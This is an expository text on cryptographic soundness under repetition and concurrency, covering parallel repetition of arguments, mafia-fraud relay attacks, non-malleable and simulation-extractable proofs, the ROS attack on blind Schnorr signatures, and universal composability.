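Sequential repetition can fail too if the copies share a secret. For example, suppose a verifier uses the same secret bit in every copy and accepts if the prover names it. A prover that guesses the bit correctly can pass every copy with the same answer, so the error stays at 1/2 whether the copies run sequentially or in parallel.

### Why three messages are safe and four are not

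Bellare and colleagues proved that parallel repetition lowers the error of three-message arguments, in which the verifier sends only one message. To see why, we try to turn a prover P* that passes *k* copies too often into a prover B that cheats in a single session. B lets the real verifier take part in one copy and plays the other *k* − 1 verifiers itself. Before B answers the real verifier, it has to judge whether the answer is likely to succeed.

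B can do this in a three-message protocol because only P*'s last message remains once the real verifier has sent its message. B can then try many messages for its own verifiers and use P*'s answers to check which of them accept. B may not be able to compute the real verifier's verdict, which can depend on hidden coins, but the other verdicts give a useful indication of it.

In a four-message protocol, the verifier and prover take turns sending two messages each, starting with the verifier. To judge a possible first answer, B would have to see how the conversation continues, which depends on the real verifier's second message. B would need to find hidden coins that fit the verifier's first message and continue from there. In the counterexample, those coins are the bit and the randomness inside B1, so finding them means breaking the encryption. A prover with unlimited computing power could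 do this, so the problem doesn't arise for proofs.

The 1997 theorem for three-message arguments guarantees much less than δ^*k*. Let *g* = 1 − δ be the probability that a single copy catches a cheating prover. Apart from a negligible term, the error of *k* copies is then at most

(32/*g*) · exp(−*g*²*k*/128).

For *g* = 1/2, this equals 64 · exp(−*k*/512). It falls below 1 only at 2,130 copies, and below 1/2, the error of a single copy, only at 2,485. An error of 2^-40 would require more than 16,300 copies, compared with 40 if the errors multiplied. Later work improved the known rate for three-message arguments, which now matches δ^*k* up to constant factors in the exponent.

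### Verifiers that hide nothing

Public-coin protocols don't have the problem that arises at four messages. The verifier's future messages are all fresh random bits, so B can continue the real verifier's side by tossing its own coins. Håstad, Pass, Pietrzak and Wikström used this to prove that parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially for public-coin arguments with any polynomial number of rounds. Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* describes the reduction.

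1. B picks one of the *k* positions at random for the real verifier.
2. When the real verifier sends a message, B picks random messages for the other verifiers. It then plays out many random continuations and counts how often P* passes all *k* copies.
3. If this happens about as often as in an ordinary attack, B keeps the messages and gives P*'s answer to the real verifier. Otherwise, it picks new messages for its own verifiers and tries again.

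If B gets through every round this way, all *k* verifiers accept at the end, including the real one. But B cannot replace the real verifier's message if that message is bad for P*.

A lemma by Ran Raz shows that this is rarely a serious problem when there are many copies. Suppose P* passes all *k* copies with probability *p*. In these successful runs, the verifiers' messages are no longer perfectly random, but the difference is spread over *k* positions. At an average position, the statistical distance from a random message is at most the square root of log(1/*p*)/*k*. If *p* is 1/1024 and *k* is 1,000, the distance is at most 0.1. A random message from the real verifier therefore looks much like one from a successful run.

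Later proofs improved the rate for public-coin arguments to the best possible one, and Huang and Kalai extended the theorem to quantum provers.

### Verifiers that stop at random

Haitner found a way to make parallel repetition lower the error of any argument, even when the verifier's coins are hidden from the prover. In a protocol with *m* rounds, each with one message from the verifier and one reply, the verifier is modified to accept and stop with probability 1/(2*m*) at the end of each round. Otherwise, it continues as before.

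Stopping early makes a single copy weaker, since the verifier sometimes accepts without completing the test. In the four-message counterexample, *m* is 2, so the verifier stops with probability 1/4 after each round. It completes the test with probability 9/16, and the error of one copy rises from 1/2 to 23/32, or about 0.72. An honest prover is at least as likely to pass as before.

But the change lets B judge its answers by assuming that the real verifier will stop at the end of the current round. A verifier that has stopped sends no further messages, so B doesn't need its hidden coins. B simulates the rest of the conversation only for the other verifiers, whose coins it chose itself.

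This assumption could make B's estimate wrong, because P* may depend on the real verifier's later messages. In the attack on the counterexample, for instance, each copy needs an opening from every other copy. If any copy stops after the first round, the remaining copies lack an opening they need, and with ten copies the chance that none stops is only about 6%.

An attack that often succeeds therefore cannot depend on more than a few particular verifiers staying until the end. If each verifier stopped after the first round with probability 1/4, the chance that 100 particular verifiers all continued would be about 3 in 10 trillion. B picks its position at random, so with enough copies it will probably pick one where the assumption does little harm.

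Haitner's original bound required many copies. Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia (2021), in *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments*, improved it from δ^(*gk*/*m*⁴) to δ^(*k*/*m*), ignoring constant factors in the exponents. As before, δ is the error of the original protocol and *g* = 1 − δ. For a protocol with four rounds and an error of 1/2, reaching 2^-40 takes about 20,480 copies by the old formula and about 160 by the new one. Berman and colleagues also constructed a protocol for which stopping at random can do no better, so the factor *m* cannot be removed from the general bound for this method.

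### Verifiers that encrypt their messages

Kai-Min Chung and Feng-Hao Liu found another repair, based on homomorphic encryption. The verifier encrypts each of its messages, using a new key in every round of every copy. The honest prover computes its answer on the encrypted message, without seeing the contents, and sends back the encrypted result. The verifier also sends the previous round's secret key, encrypted under the new key, so that the prover can use earlier messages in its computation.

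In the two-copy counterexample, the prover can then no longer send B2 to verifier 1, because it has B2 only encrypted under a key from the second copy, and verifier 1 expects an answer encrypted under a key from the first. More generally, the prover has no readable messages to carry from one copy to another. The encryption does not change the number of rounds, and it changes the error of a single copy by at most a negligible amount.

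Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments*, proved the best possible bound for this method. If the original protocol has an error of δ, then *k* parallel copies of the encrypted version have an error of at most

δ^*k* + a negligible term,

for any polynomial number of copies and rounds. The theorem also covers provers with quantum computers. Earlier bounds were weaker even for ordinary provers.

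The proof is easier to follow when the prover is ordinary. Suppose P* passes all *k* encrypted copies with probability *p*. B again plays *k* − 1 verifiers itself, and now also encrypts the real verifier's messages.

1. Before the session starts, B runs P* with encryptions of 0 in place of the real verifier's messages. It tries different coins for its own verifiers until they all accept, and keeps those coins.
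2. When a real message arrives, B encrypts it and puts it in place of the corresponding encryption of 0. It tries different encryption randomness until its own verifiers all accept again.
3. B decrypts P*'s answer for this copy and sends it to the real verifier.

P* cannot distinguish an encrypted message from an encrypted 0, so the replacement doesn't noticeably change how often P* passes the other copies. B can therefore judge P*'s answers without knowing what the real verifier will send later. B convinces the real verifier in a single session with probability close to the *k*-th root of *p*, which would exceed δ if *p* were noticeably above δ^*k*.

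Passes in the other copies can also mislead B. Suppose P* passes all ten copies with probability 1/1000 and otherwise fails in exactly one copy, chosen at random. If B's own nine verifiers accept, the real verifier will accept with a probability of only about 1%, but the proof requires about 50%, the tenth root of 1/1000.

But this P* passes any particular nine copies with a probability of about 10%, far more than the 0.2% that an attack on nine copies would need to count as equally strong. B can therefore play one verifier itself for the whole attack and treat P* as an attacker on nine copies. B repeats this step until no such imbalance remains or only one copy is left. Ran Canetti, Shai Halevi and Michael Steiner introduced this idea in earlier work on parallel repetition.

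For quantum provers, B cannot go back and try again, because checking whether its verifiers accept disturbs the prover's state. Brakerski and colleagues use a procedure that approximately restores that state, replaces the encrypted 0 with the real message, and then repeats the check. The result also gives short, constant-round arguments with negligible error for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Earlier constructions needed indistinguishability obfuscation.

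The negligible term limits how low an error repetition can guarantee. A prover that breaks the encryption may be able to coordinate the copies again, so running a thousand copies doesn't guarantee an error of 2^-1000. Quantum homomorphic encryption exists if learning with errors, a problem about noisy linear equations, is hard for quantum computers. Only the general, unstructured form of the problem needs to be hard, so an attack that works only on structured lattices would not undermine the assumption. It could still affect the many fast homomorphic schemes that use such lattices.

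### Accepting a few failures

Requiring a pass in every copy works badly if honest provers sometimes fail. A prover that passes each copy with probability 90% passes 40 out of 40 only about 1.5% of the time. The verifier can instead accept if at least *t* of the *k* copies succeed. Brakerski and colleagues prove that with encrypted messages, the error is then at most

Pr[at least *t* heads in *k* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability δ] + a negligible term.

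A cheating prover therefore can't do noticeably better than by making independent attempts that each succeed with probability δ. For 40 copies with an error of 1/2 each, the threshold has the following effect.

| Passes required | Soundness error, without the negligible term | Chance that an honest prover with a 90% pass rate succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion (2^-40) | 1.5% |
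| 35 of 40 | 1 in 1.4 million | 79% |
| 30 of 40 | 1 in 900 | 99.9% |

With a threshold of 30, the sum behind the error is

[C(40,30) + C(40,31) + … + C(40,40)] / 2^40 = 1,221,246,132 / 2^40 ≈ 0.0011,

where C(40,*j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* copies out of 40. Tolerating ten failures therefore makes the error more than a billion times larger. The verifier can compensate by running more copies. With 212 copies and a threshold of 159, which is again three quarters, the error is back below 2^-40.

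### When sequential repetition is still the better choice

Designers who also want zero knowledge may prefer to run the copies sequentially, since parallel repetition doesn't preserve zero knowledge in general. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a setting where zero knowledge is wanted, in which an AI system draws a conclusion from confidential data with the help of an oracle, such as a doctor or a laboratory. For instance, the system may claim that a secret molecule passes a series of laboratory tests, and the verifier should be able to check the claim without learning what the molecule is.

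Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even if the verifier may work as long as the original computation. Suppose a table has a row for every possible molecule, a column for every test, and random results, and the claim is that some row contains only passes. If no such row exists, a cheating prover can pick a row at random, pretend that it contains only passes, and otherwise follow the honest program. A verifier that never looks at this row sees the same thing as it would if the claim were true. A sound verifier therefore has to look up the row, which requires knowing the molecule. The same result holds for debate, in which two provers argue for opposite answers, provided that the honest opponent is efficient.

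The impossibility no longer holds if the laboratory, which acts as the oracle, signs every test result. The prover can then give a zero-knowledge argument that it has a complete record of a successful computation with a valid signature on every result, so the verifier sees neither the record nor the molecule. But everyone has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to protect both its key and the queries it receives.

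One session of this argument has a soundness error of 3/4 plus a negligible term. Chiesa and colleagues reduce this error by running λ sessions one after another, where λ is the security parameter. The soundness errors multiply, giving (3/4)^λ apart from negligible terms. The zero-knowledge errors add, because each session gives the verifier another chance to distinguish the real conversation from the simulated one. Each session's zero-knowledge error is at most 2^-λ, so the total is at most λ · 2^-λ.

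For λ = 128, the product (3/4)^128 is about 2^-53, and the zero-knowledge error is at most 2^-121. The protocol takes 2λ + 1 rounds, or 257 here. Bringing (3/4)^*k* below 2^-128 would require 309 sessions.

Multiplying the error across sessions lowers only the chance of passing without a valid signed record. A prover that forged a signature could use the same forged record in every session and pass them all. The probability of forgery is negligible if the signature scheme is secure, but extra sessions don't reduce it.

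Running the copies in parallel would save most of the rounds, but the simulator would have to guess all 128 challenges in the same attempt, whereas in sequential sessions it can guess them one at a time.

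## What can a prover gain by relaying messages between sessions?

An amateur who barely knows the rules of chess can score one point out of two against a pair of grandmasters. The amateur takes black against the first and white against the second, plays the first grandmaster's opening move in the second game, uses the second grandmaster's reply in the first game, and continues copying moves between the games. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so the amateur wins one game and loses the other, or draws both. Each grandmaster sees only moves made by another grandmaster, and would be wrong to conclude from them that the amateur plays well.

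A prover can do the same with proofs. The prover that swapped ciphertexts between two parallel copies of a test was relaying messages between verifiers. An attacker can also relay messages between a verifier and an honest prover in another session.

### A diner identified at the jeweller's

*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) describes such an attack on an identification protocol by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. An authority publishes a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. It derives a number *m* from Alice's name and gives her a secret number *w* such that *w*² = *m* modulo *n*. One round goes as follows, with all calculations modulo *n*.

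1. Alice picks a random number *r* and sends its square, *t*.
2. The verifier sends a random bit.
3. Alice sends *a* = *r* if the bit is 0, and *a* = *r* · *w* if it is 1.
4. The verifier checks that *a*² equals *t* or *t* · *m*, depending on the bit.

With *n* = 77 and *w* = 10, for example, *m* is 23. If Alice picks *r* = 5, she sends *t* = 25 and answers the bit 1 with 50. She passes because 50² and 25 · 23 both leave a remainder of 36 when divided by 77. As in the graph isomorphism test, someone who has to guess the bit passes each round with probability 1/2.

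Suppose Alice wants to pay at a restaurant whose owner is in radio contact with an accomplice at a jeweller's. When Alice starts to identify herself, the accomplice picks a diamond and claims to be Alice. Alice's card sends *t* to the restaurant, and the accomplice passes it to the jeweller. The owner and the accomplice then relay the jeweller's bit to Alice's card and her answer to the jeweller. The jeweller always accepts, however many rounds there are, because Alice answers every one correctly.

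Desmedt and colleagues call this the mafia fraud, after Shamir's remark in the press that he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times in a row and its owners still could not impersonate him. He is right that they could not do so after his visits, because the protocol is zero-knowledge and they learn nothing about *w*, but the fraud takes place during a visit. Bengio, Brassard and colleagues therefore list two kinds of impostor, one who has acted as verifier in the past and one who is doing so now.

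The protocol still guarantees, for one session, that whoever passes reliably must know *w*. Cryptographers prove this by rewinding the prover to the point just after it sent *t*, getting its answers to both bits, and dividing one by the other. In the example, 50 divided by 5 gives the secret, 10. The prover that the jeweller faces is everything at the other end of the conversation, including the radio link and Alice's card, and rewinding all of it does produce *w*. The jeweller's mistake is to attribute this knowledge to the person at the counter.

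The jeweller could check the customer's appearance if the authority had included a physical description in the data from which it derived *m*. Desmedt and colleagues point out that a perfect check would make the protocol unnecessary, because Alice could show her secret to every verifier and nobody else would match the description.

### Altering a proof on the way

The attacker can also change the messages it relays. In a later version of the protocol, by Uriel Feige, Fiat and Shamir, people choose their own secrets and publish the squares. If Alice's number is *m*, Bob can publish *m*′ = 4*m* as his own without knowing a square root of it. When he has to prove that he knows one, he relays the messages of a session with Alice and doubles her answer whenever the bit is 1.

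In the example, *m*′ is 15. Bob turns Alice's answer of 50 into 100, which is 23 modulo 77. Both 23² and 25 · 15 are 67 modulo 77, so the verifier accepts. A verifier that checked for exact copies, or for two people proving the same statement, would not detect this.

*Non-malleable cryptography* (1991), by Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, introduced the property that rules this out. A proof is non-malleable if receiving it doesn't let anyone prove a different statement that they couldn't have proved alone. The same idea applies to encryption and commitments. If encryption is malleable, a company bidding for a contract might be able to turn a rival's encrypted bid into a slightly lower one without reading it.

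Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleability*, use a coin toss to show why secrecy is not enough. Alice sends a judge an encrypted random bit, then Bob does the same, and the result is the exclusive or of the two bits. Bob can't read Alice's bit, but in the Goldwasser-Micali encryption scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the exclusive or of their bits. Bob multiplies Alice's ciphertext by a fresh encryption of 0 and sends the product, which looks new but encrypts her bit, so the result is always 0. If he uses an encryption of 1 instead, the result is always 1. Requiring Bob to prove that he knows his bit may not help, because he might be able to adapt Alice's proof too.

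For interactive proofs, Barak and colleagues gave the first protocol that is both non-malleable and zero-knowledge in any number of concurrent sessions without setup. Their simulator reproduces everything the attacker sees and also outputs a witness for each statement the attacker proves to an honest verifier. A witness is information that shows why a statement is true, such as the root *w*. The attacker must therefore have been able to find these witnesses without the honest provers' help. The number of rounds grows with the security level, and the honest provers' statements must be fixed in advance. Yehuda Lindell had shown that no such protocol exists if honest parties choose their statements in response to earlier results. This limit also matters for universal composability, the general framework for these attacks.

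### Proofs that stay sound among fake ones

With one-message proofs, a simulator that prepares the common random string, or holds secret information about it, can produce fake proofs. Larger security arguments often replace real proofs with these fakes to show that the attacker learns nothing. The attacker then sees fake proofs, possibly of false statements, and ordinary soundness does not necessarily prevent it from turning one into a fake proof of its own.

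Amit Sahai defined the missing guarantee, simulation soundness, in 1999. His construction worked only for a number of proofs fixed in advance, and the length of the common string grew with the square of that number. In 2001, De Santis, Di Crescenzo and colleagues removed the limit in *Robust Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge*, with a construction in which the length of the string depends only on the security level.

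One design puts a commitment to the seed of a pseudorandom function into the common string. No prover knows the seed. To prove a statement, the prover creates a new pair of signature keys and picks a random value *u*. It then proves that either the statement is true or *u* is the function's output for the new public key, without revealing which, and signs the whole message.

The simulator knows the seed, so it can compute the right *u* and prove any statement, even a false one. To do the same, an attacker must either guess the function's output for a new public key or forge a signature under a key from a proof it has seen. Seeing more fake proofs doesn't make either task noticeably easier.

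Simulation soundness concerns only false statements, so it would not have helped the jeweller. The number *m* does have a square root, and the question is who knows it. Simulation extractability covers this case by requiring that anyone who produces a new accepted proof has a witness for it, even after seeing fake proofs. De Santis and colleagues achieve this for any polynomial number of proofs. Simulation extractability implies simulation soundness because a false statement has no witness.

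| Property | What the attacker sees | What it must not be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Non-malleability | Honest proofs, possibly while they are still in progress | A proof of a different statement that it could not have proved alone |
| Simulation soundness | Simulated proofs of any statements it chooses, including false ones | A new accepted proof of a false statement |
| Simulation extractability | The same simulated proofs | A new accepted proof without having a witness for the statement |

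All three definitions make an exception for exact copies, because anyone who receives a one-message proof can forward it unchanged and the next verifier will accept it too.

### What a session name can stop

To prevent copying, the parties can make the session's name part of the statement. Alice then proves "I know a root of *m*, and this proof is for the jeweller's session 4817" instead of just "I know a root of *m*". If both sides contribute a fresh random number to the name, an honest party will almost never see the same name twice, so a proof copied into another session will almost always carry the wrong name. If the proof is simulation-extractable, an attacker would need its own witness to make a proof with the right name.

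The check has to depend on the verifier's name. If Alice's card only sent "for the restaurant" before the usual messages, the accomplice could send "for the jeweller" instead and relay the rest, since *t* and *a* would be the same under either name. One way to do this is for the card to sign the verifier's name together with a random number that the verifier has just sent.

Parties who don't know each other can use a fresh signature key as a temporary name. Dwork and Naor describe an encryption scheme that does this. The recipient publishes a list of pairs of encryption keys, and each bit of the sender's fresh public key selects one key from each pair. The sender encrypts the message under every selected key, proves that all the ciphertexts contain the same message, and signs the result. If the sender's key begins 101 and an attacker switches to one that begins 100, the attacker has to encrypt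 a related message under the other key in the third pair, but has no encryption of the original message under that key to adapt.

Including the verifier's name in the signed message does not stop an attacker that relays everything unchanged. The restaurant's terminal can pass on the jeweller's name and random number, and Alice's card will sign for the jeweller. The signature contains the correct name, but this protects Alice only if her card shows her the name and she reads it. The jeweller can also measure how long each answer takes. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond and must go to the card and back, so an answer that arrives within one microsecond comes from at most 150 metres away.

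A prover who cooperates with the attacker is harder to defend against. In an example from Desmedt and colleagues, a woman rents her passport secret to a traveller, then commits a crime at home while border records show her abroad. The traveller knows the secret, so every proof is genuine and carries the name that matches it.

### One signature more than the signer issued

An attacker can also combine answers from many sessions into a new answer that belongs to none of them. *On the (in)security of ROS* (Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues, 2021) describes a clear practical example, an attack on blind signatures. In a blind signature scheme, a signer signs messages without seeing them. A bank, for example, could sign digital coins this way without being able to trace how customers spend them. A customer who takes part in 256 sessions should end up with at most 256 coins.

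In the scheme named after Claus Schnorr, the signer has a secret number *x* and publishes *X* = *xG*, where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Points can be added and multiplied by whole numbers, but finding *x* from *X* is hard. The arithmetic on numbers is modulo a prime *p*. A signature on a message consists of a point *R* and a number *s* such that

*sG* = *R* + *cX*, where *c* is a hash of *R* and the message.

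To issue a blind Schnorr signature, the signer sends *R* = *rG* for a random *r*, the user sends back the challenge *c*, and the signer replies with *s* = *r* + *cx*. An honest user disguises *R* and *c* so the signer won't recognise the signature later, but the attack doesn't need this step.

The attacker needs at least as many open sessions as *p* has binary digits. We number the sessions from *i* = 0.

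1. The attacker opens all the sessions and receives a point *Rᵢ* in each. It doesn't send any challenges yet.
2. For each session, it picks two messages and computes the challenge that goes with each. Call these two challenges *uᵢ* and *vᵢ*. It will send one of them later.
3. It gives each session the weight *wᵢ* = 2^*i* / (*vᵢ* − *uᵢ*). If the challenge *cᵢ* that it eventually sends is *uᵢ*, the product *wᵢ*(*cᵢ* − *uᵢ*) is 0. If it is *vᵢ*, the product is 2^*i*.
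4. It adds up the points *wᵢ*(*Rᵢ* + *uᵢX*) over all sessions to get a new point *R*\*. It hashes *R*\* with an extra message of its choice, which gives the challenge *c*\* for the extra signature.
5. It writes *c*\* in binary. Where digit *i* is 0, it sends *uᵢ* in session *i*, and where the digit is 1, it sends *vᵢ*. The products from step 3 now add up to exactly *c*\*.
6. It receives a valid reply *sᵢ* in every session and adds up the numbers *wᵢsᵢ* to get *s*\*.

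The pair *R*\*, *s*\* is a valid signature on the extra message. Each reply satisfies *sᵢG* = *Rᵢ* + *cᵢX*, so adding the replies with their weights gives

*s*\**G* = Σ *wᵢ*(*Rᵢ* + *cᵢX*) = *R*\* + Σ *wᵢ*(*cᵢ* − *uᵢ*)*X* = *R*\* + *c*\**X*.

A small example uses *p* = 7 and plain numbers instead of points, with *G* = 1 and *X* = *x* = 3. Since 7 has three binary digits, three sessions are enough. *R*\* is 2, and the hash for the extra message is 6, which is 2 + 4.

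| Session | *R* | *u* and *v* | Weight | Contribution to 6 | Challenge sent | Reply *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 and 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted replies sum to 5 · 5 + 2 · 0 + 2 · 1 = 27, which is 6 modulo 7. The check value is 2 + 6 · 3 = 20, which is also 6 modulo 7.

Session names don't prevent this attack, because the attacker answers every session under that session's name with a correct challenge, and the extra signature has its own point. The attack works because the attacker sees all the points *Rᵢ* before choosing any challenge. It can't do this if the signer completes each session before opening the next.

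### How many open sessions are enough?

The underlying task, finding challenges that satisfy one more linear equation than there are sessions, is called the ROS problem. In 2002, David Wagner showed how to solve it faster than expected, but his method still required a lot of computation. The attack by Benhamouda and colleagues takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer for a 256-bit curve with 256 open sessions.

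With fewer sessions, the attacker can combine the two methods. For example, an attacker with 197 sessions can use 31 of them for Wagner's method, which finds a combination of hash values small enough to write in 166 binary digits. The other 166 sessions supply those digits. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) reduced the number of sessions needed for an attack that takes only seconds by writing the target in bases higher than binary.

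| Open sessions on a 256-bit curve | Method | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Wagner | about 2^55 steps |
| 128 | Combined | about 2^32 steps |
| 197 | Combined | about 2^20 steps |
| 192 | Higher bases (2025) | a few seconds |
| 256 | Binary digits (2021) | a few seconds |

A limit of 100 open sessions would slow the attack but not prevent it, and large web servers handle millions of connections at once. Larger curves help only moderately. With a 512-bit prime, the attack works with 253 sessions and about 2^53 steps.

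A bank may be able to tolerate one extra coin for every 256. But the same method works on schemes in which several parties sign jointly, where the extra signature can be on a message that the honest signer never approved. Benhamouda and colleagues list these schemes among those affected.

| Type of scheme | Affected schemes |
|---|---|
| Blind signatures | Schnorr, Okamoto–Schnorr |
| Partially blind signatures, where the signer sees some of the content, such as an expiry date | Abe–Okamoto |
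| Conditional blind signatures, where the signer secretly decides whether the signature will be valid | An extension of Okamoto–Schnorr, proposed for electronic voting |
| Multi-signatures, where every member of a group signs | CoSi, the first two-round version of MuSig |
| Threshold signatures, where a large enough part of a group signs | A 2007 scheme by Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin, the original FROST |
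| Anonymous credentials | Anonymous Credentials Light |

The attack contradicts the designers' claims about the multi-signatures. Most of the other schemes had security proofs only for sequential sessions or a small number of concurrent ones, and these proofs remain correct. The proof for Okamoto–Schnorr, for instance, allows a number of parallel sessions that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the security level. Before 2021, designers could hope that this limit was just a weakness of the proof.

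### Schemes that withstand concurrent sessions

Some schemes escaped the 2021 attack only because their challenges have a different form. Katsumata, Lai and Reichle (2024), in *Breaking Parallel ROS*, adapted the attack to three of them, CSI-Otter, Blaze+ and BlindOR, which rely on lattices or on maps between elliptic curves. Ricardo, Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing two ROS attack variants*, broke another scheme, BZ, two years after it was published with a security proof and a claim that it resisted the ROS attack.

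FROST's repair binds each message to its session. Each signer now sends two points, *D* and *E*, and contributes *D* + *hE* to the joint signature, where *h* is a hash that covers the message and every signer's points. If the attacker tries a second message, *h* changes and so does the honest signer's contribution, so the attacker can no longer hold that contribution fixed while preparing two challenges. MuSig first added a third round. Its successor, MuSig2 (2021), went back to two rounds with a method similar to FROST's and has a security proof for concurrent sessions.

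Georg Fuchsbauer, Antoine Plouviez and Yannick Seurin proposed a variant of Schnorr's blind signature scheme in which the user prepares two sessions and the signer completes only one, chosen at random. An attacker doesn't know in advance which replies it will get, so it can't plan its weighted sum. The scheme's security depends on the hardness of a modified ROS problem, which was new and little studied in 2021.

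Julia Kastner, Julian Loss and Jiayu Xu proved that an older scheme by Masayuki Abe is secure for concurrent sessions in the algebraic group model, which assumes that an attacker can compute new points only by combining points it has received. In 2022, Stefano Tessaro and Chenzhi Zhu presented schemes with signatures about half as long as Abe's. Their security proofs rely on the hardness of another variant of the ROS problem, and they showed, without any unproven assumption, that an attacker needs exponentially many hash computations to solve it.

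A signer can keep Schnorr's original scheme if it runs only one session at a time. There is also a proof for this case in the algebraic group model. But a user who stops halfway then delays everyone else until the signer abandons the session. Blind versions of RSA and BLS signatures avoid the delay because each session consists of one request and one reply. The signer sends nothing before it receives the request, so the attacker has no open sessions to combine.

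## What does universal composability guarantee, and at what price?

The ROS attack broke most of its targets in settings that their security proofs didn't cover. Designers can extend a security definition whenever someone finds a new setting, but the definition becomes more complicated and still covers only the settings it lists. In *Universally Composable Security*, Canetti (2001) instead has the designer analyse a single session against a standard strict enough that any protocol meeting it stays secure in any setting.

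### A trusted party as the specification

The standard compares the protocol with an imaginary run in which a trusted party does the job perfectly. The comparison involves four programs.

- The ideal functionality, F, is the trusted party's program. It takes the parties' inputs, gives them their outputs, and specifies what an attacker may learn or influence.
- The attacker, A, controls the network and the dishonest parties in the real run.
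- The environment, E, stands for everything outside the session, such as other protocols, the attackers on them and the people who use the results. It chooses the parties' inputs, sees their outputs and can exchange messages with the attacker at any time.
- The simulator, S, takes the attacker's place in the ideal run. It has to show E what A would have shown it, using only what F reveals.

In the real run, the parties follow the protocol π. In the ideal run, they only pass their inputs to F and hand its outputs to E. At the end, E outputs a single bit. The protocol π realises F if for every efficient A there is an efficient S such that, for every efficient E,

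|Pr[E outputs 1 in the real run] − Pr[E outputs 1 in the ideal run]| is negligible.

An attacker can then do no harm in the real run that it couldn't do against the trusted party, because E would otherwise detect the difference.

An earlier definition let E act only before the session started and after it ended. Canetti's definition lets E communicate with the attacker throughout, so E can carry a message from the middle of this session into another one and bring back the answer. The simulator has to respond while this exchange is happening. It can't rewind E, just as a real attacker can't rewind events outside the session.

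E also receives every verdict. The reusable garbled circuit is sound only while the client hides its verdicts, so it can't meet the standard as a service for many inputs.

### Replacing one session at a time

Suppose a payment system ρ needs a proof for every payment and calls the trusted party F each time. Let ρ′ be the same system with a real session of π in place of each call. By the composition theorem, if π realises F, then for every attacker on ρ′ there is an attacker on ρ such that no efficient environment can tell the two systems apart. It follows that if ρ realises a larger task G, so does ρ′.

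The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that E can distinguish the two systems with advantage ε when they contain *t* sessions.

1. Line up *t* + 1 systems. In system 0, every session uses F and its own copy of the simulator. In system 1, the first session is real, in system 2 the first two are, and so on up to system *t*, where all of them are.
2. The differences between neighbouring systems add up to at least ε. If we pick a neighbouring pair at random, E distinguishes the two with an average advantage of at least ε/*t*.
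3. Build a new environment, E′, which picks a number *i* from 1 to *t* at random. It runs E, the rest of the payment system and all the sessions except the *i*-th by itself. For the *i*-th session, it uses the single session that it is supposed to test.
4. If that session is real, E sees system *i*. If it is ideal, E sees system *i* − 1. By copying E's output, E′ distinguishes a single real session from an ideal one with average advantage ε/*t*.

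If no environment of this size can do so with an advantage above η, then

ε ≤ *t* · η.

If the advantage for one session is 2^-60, the total for a million sessions is at most 2^-40. The bound has the same form as *s* · δ, and its proof also picks a session at random. But this proof works even if the verifiers have secret keys, because E′ runs both sides of the other sessions and can create their keys itself. E′ can't do this if two sessions share a key. So a verifier that keeps one key for many conversations has to count as one long session, and the designer has to prove that whole session secure.

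The proof also requires an efficient simulator, since E′ runs up to *t* − 1 copies of it. If the copies worked by rewinding, each would have to rewind the others, and the work could again double with each layer of nested sessions.

### The witness behind every acceptance

For zero-knowledge proofs, the trusted party does the following.

1. The prover sends it a statement *x* and a witness *w*.
2. It checks that *w* is valid for *x*. For the claim that two graphs are isomorphic, it carries out the renaming *w* and compares the results.
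3. If the check succeeds, it tells the verifier that *x* is true. It never reveals *w*.

Soundness follows from comparing the real and ideal runs. Suppose a cheating prover gets an honest verifier to accept a particular false statement *x* with probability *d*. An environment that has *x* from the start can direct this attack and output 1 if the verifier accepts. In the ideal run, the verifier never accepts *x*, because no one can send a valid witness for it. The environment therefore distinguishes the two runs with advantage *d*, so *d* must be negligible. By the composition theorem, this remains true whatever else runs alongside the protocol.

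This argument doesn't apply directly if the prover chooses its statement during the attack, because an efficient environment may be unable to recognise that the statement is false. The definition still guarantees that no efficient environment can distinguish the whole system from one in which somebody supplied a valid witness before every acceptance.

When the prover is dishonest, the environment controls it and sends messages that would convince a real verifier. In the ideal run, the simulator must extract this witness *w* from those messages and give it to F. Otherwise, the ideal verifier will not accept, and the environment will distinguish the ideal run from the real one.

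The simulator S can't rewind the environment E to get a second answer. Reading the attacker's program, as the simulator does in Barak's resettably sound arguments, doesn't help either. The definition fixes S before E, and the attacker might only relay messages while E makes all the decisions, in which case the attacker's program would contain nothing useful. Extraction also has to work while other provers' proofs are in circulation, so the protocol must be non-malleable.

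### Without setup, the simulator is an attack

Canetti and Fischlin, in *Universally Composable Commitments*, show that two parties can't build a universally composable commitment without some form of setup. In the ideal commitment, a trusted party receives a bit from the sender, tells the receiver only that the sender has committed, and reveals the bit when the sender opens the commitment. To prove the impossibility, they consider a dishonest sender whose every move comes from the environment.

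1. The environment picks a random bit, runs the honest sender's program on it and passes the messages to the other side. Later it opens the commitment and checks which bit the receiver gets.
2. In the ideal run, the simulator must give the trusted party a bit before the opening. If it only guesses, the receiver gets the wrong bit half the time and the environment notices. The simulator therefore has to read the bit from the committing messages.
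3. It does so by exchanging messages in the receiver's place, without rewinding. With no setup, it has no power that an ordinary receiver lacks.
4. A dishonest receiver can therefore run the simulator in a session with an honest sender and read the bit before the opening. The commitment hides nothing.

Zero-knowledge proofs fail in the same way. If a simulator could extract the witness from a prover it can't rewind, a dishonest verifier could use the same method to extract the witness from an honest prover.

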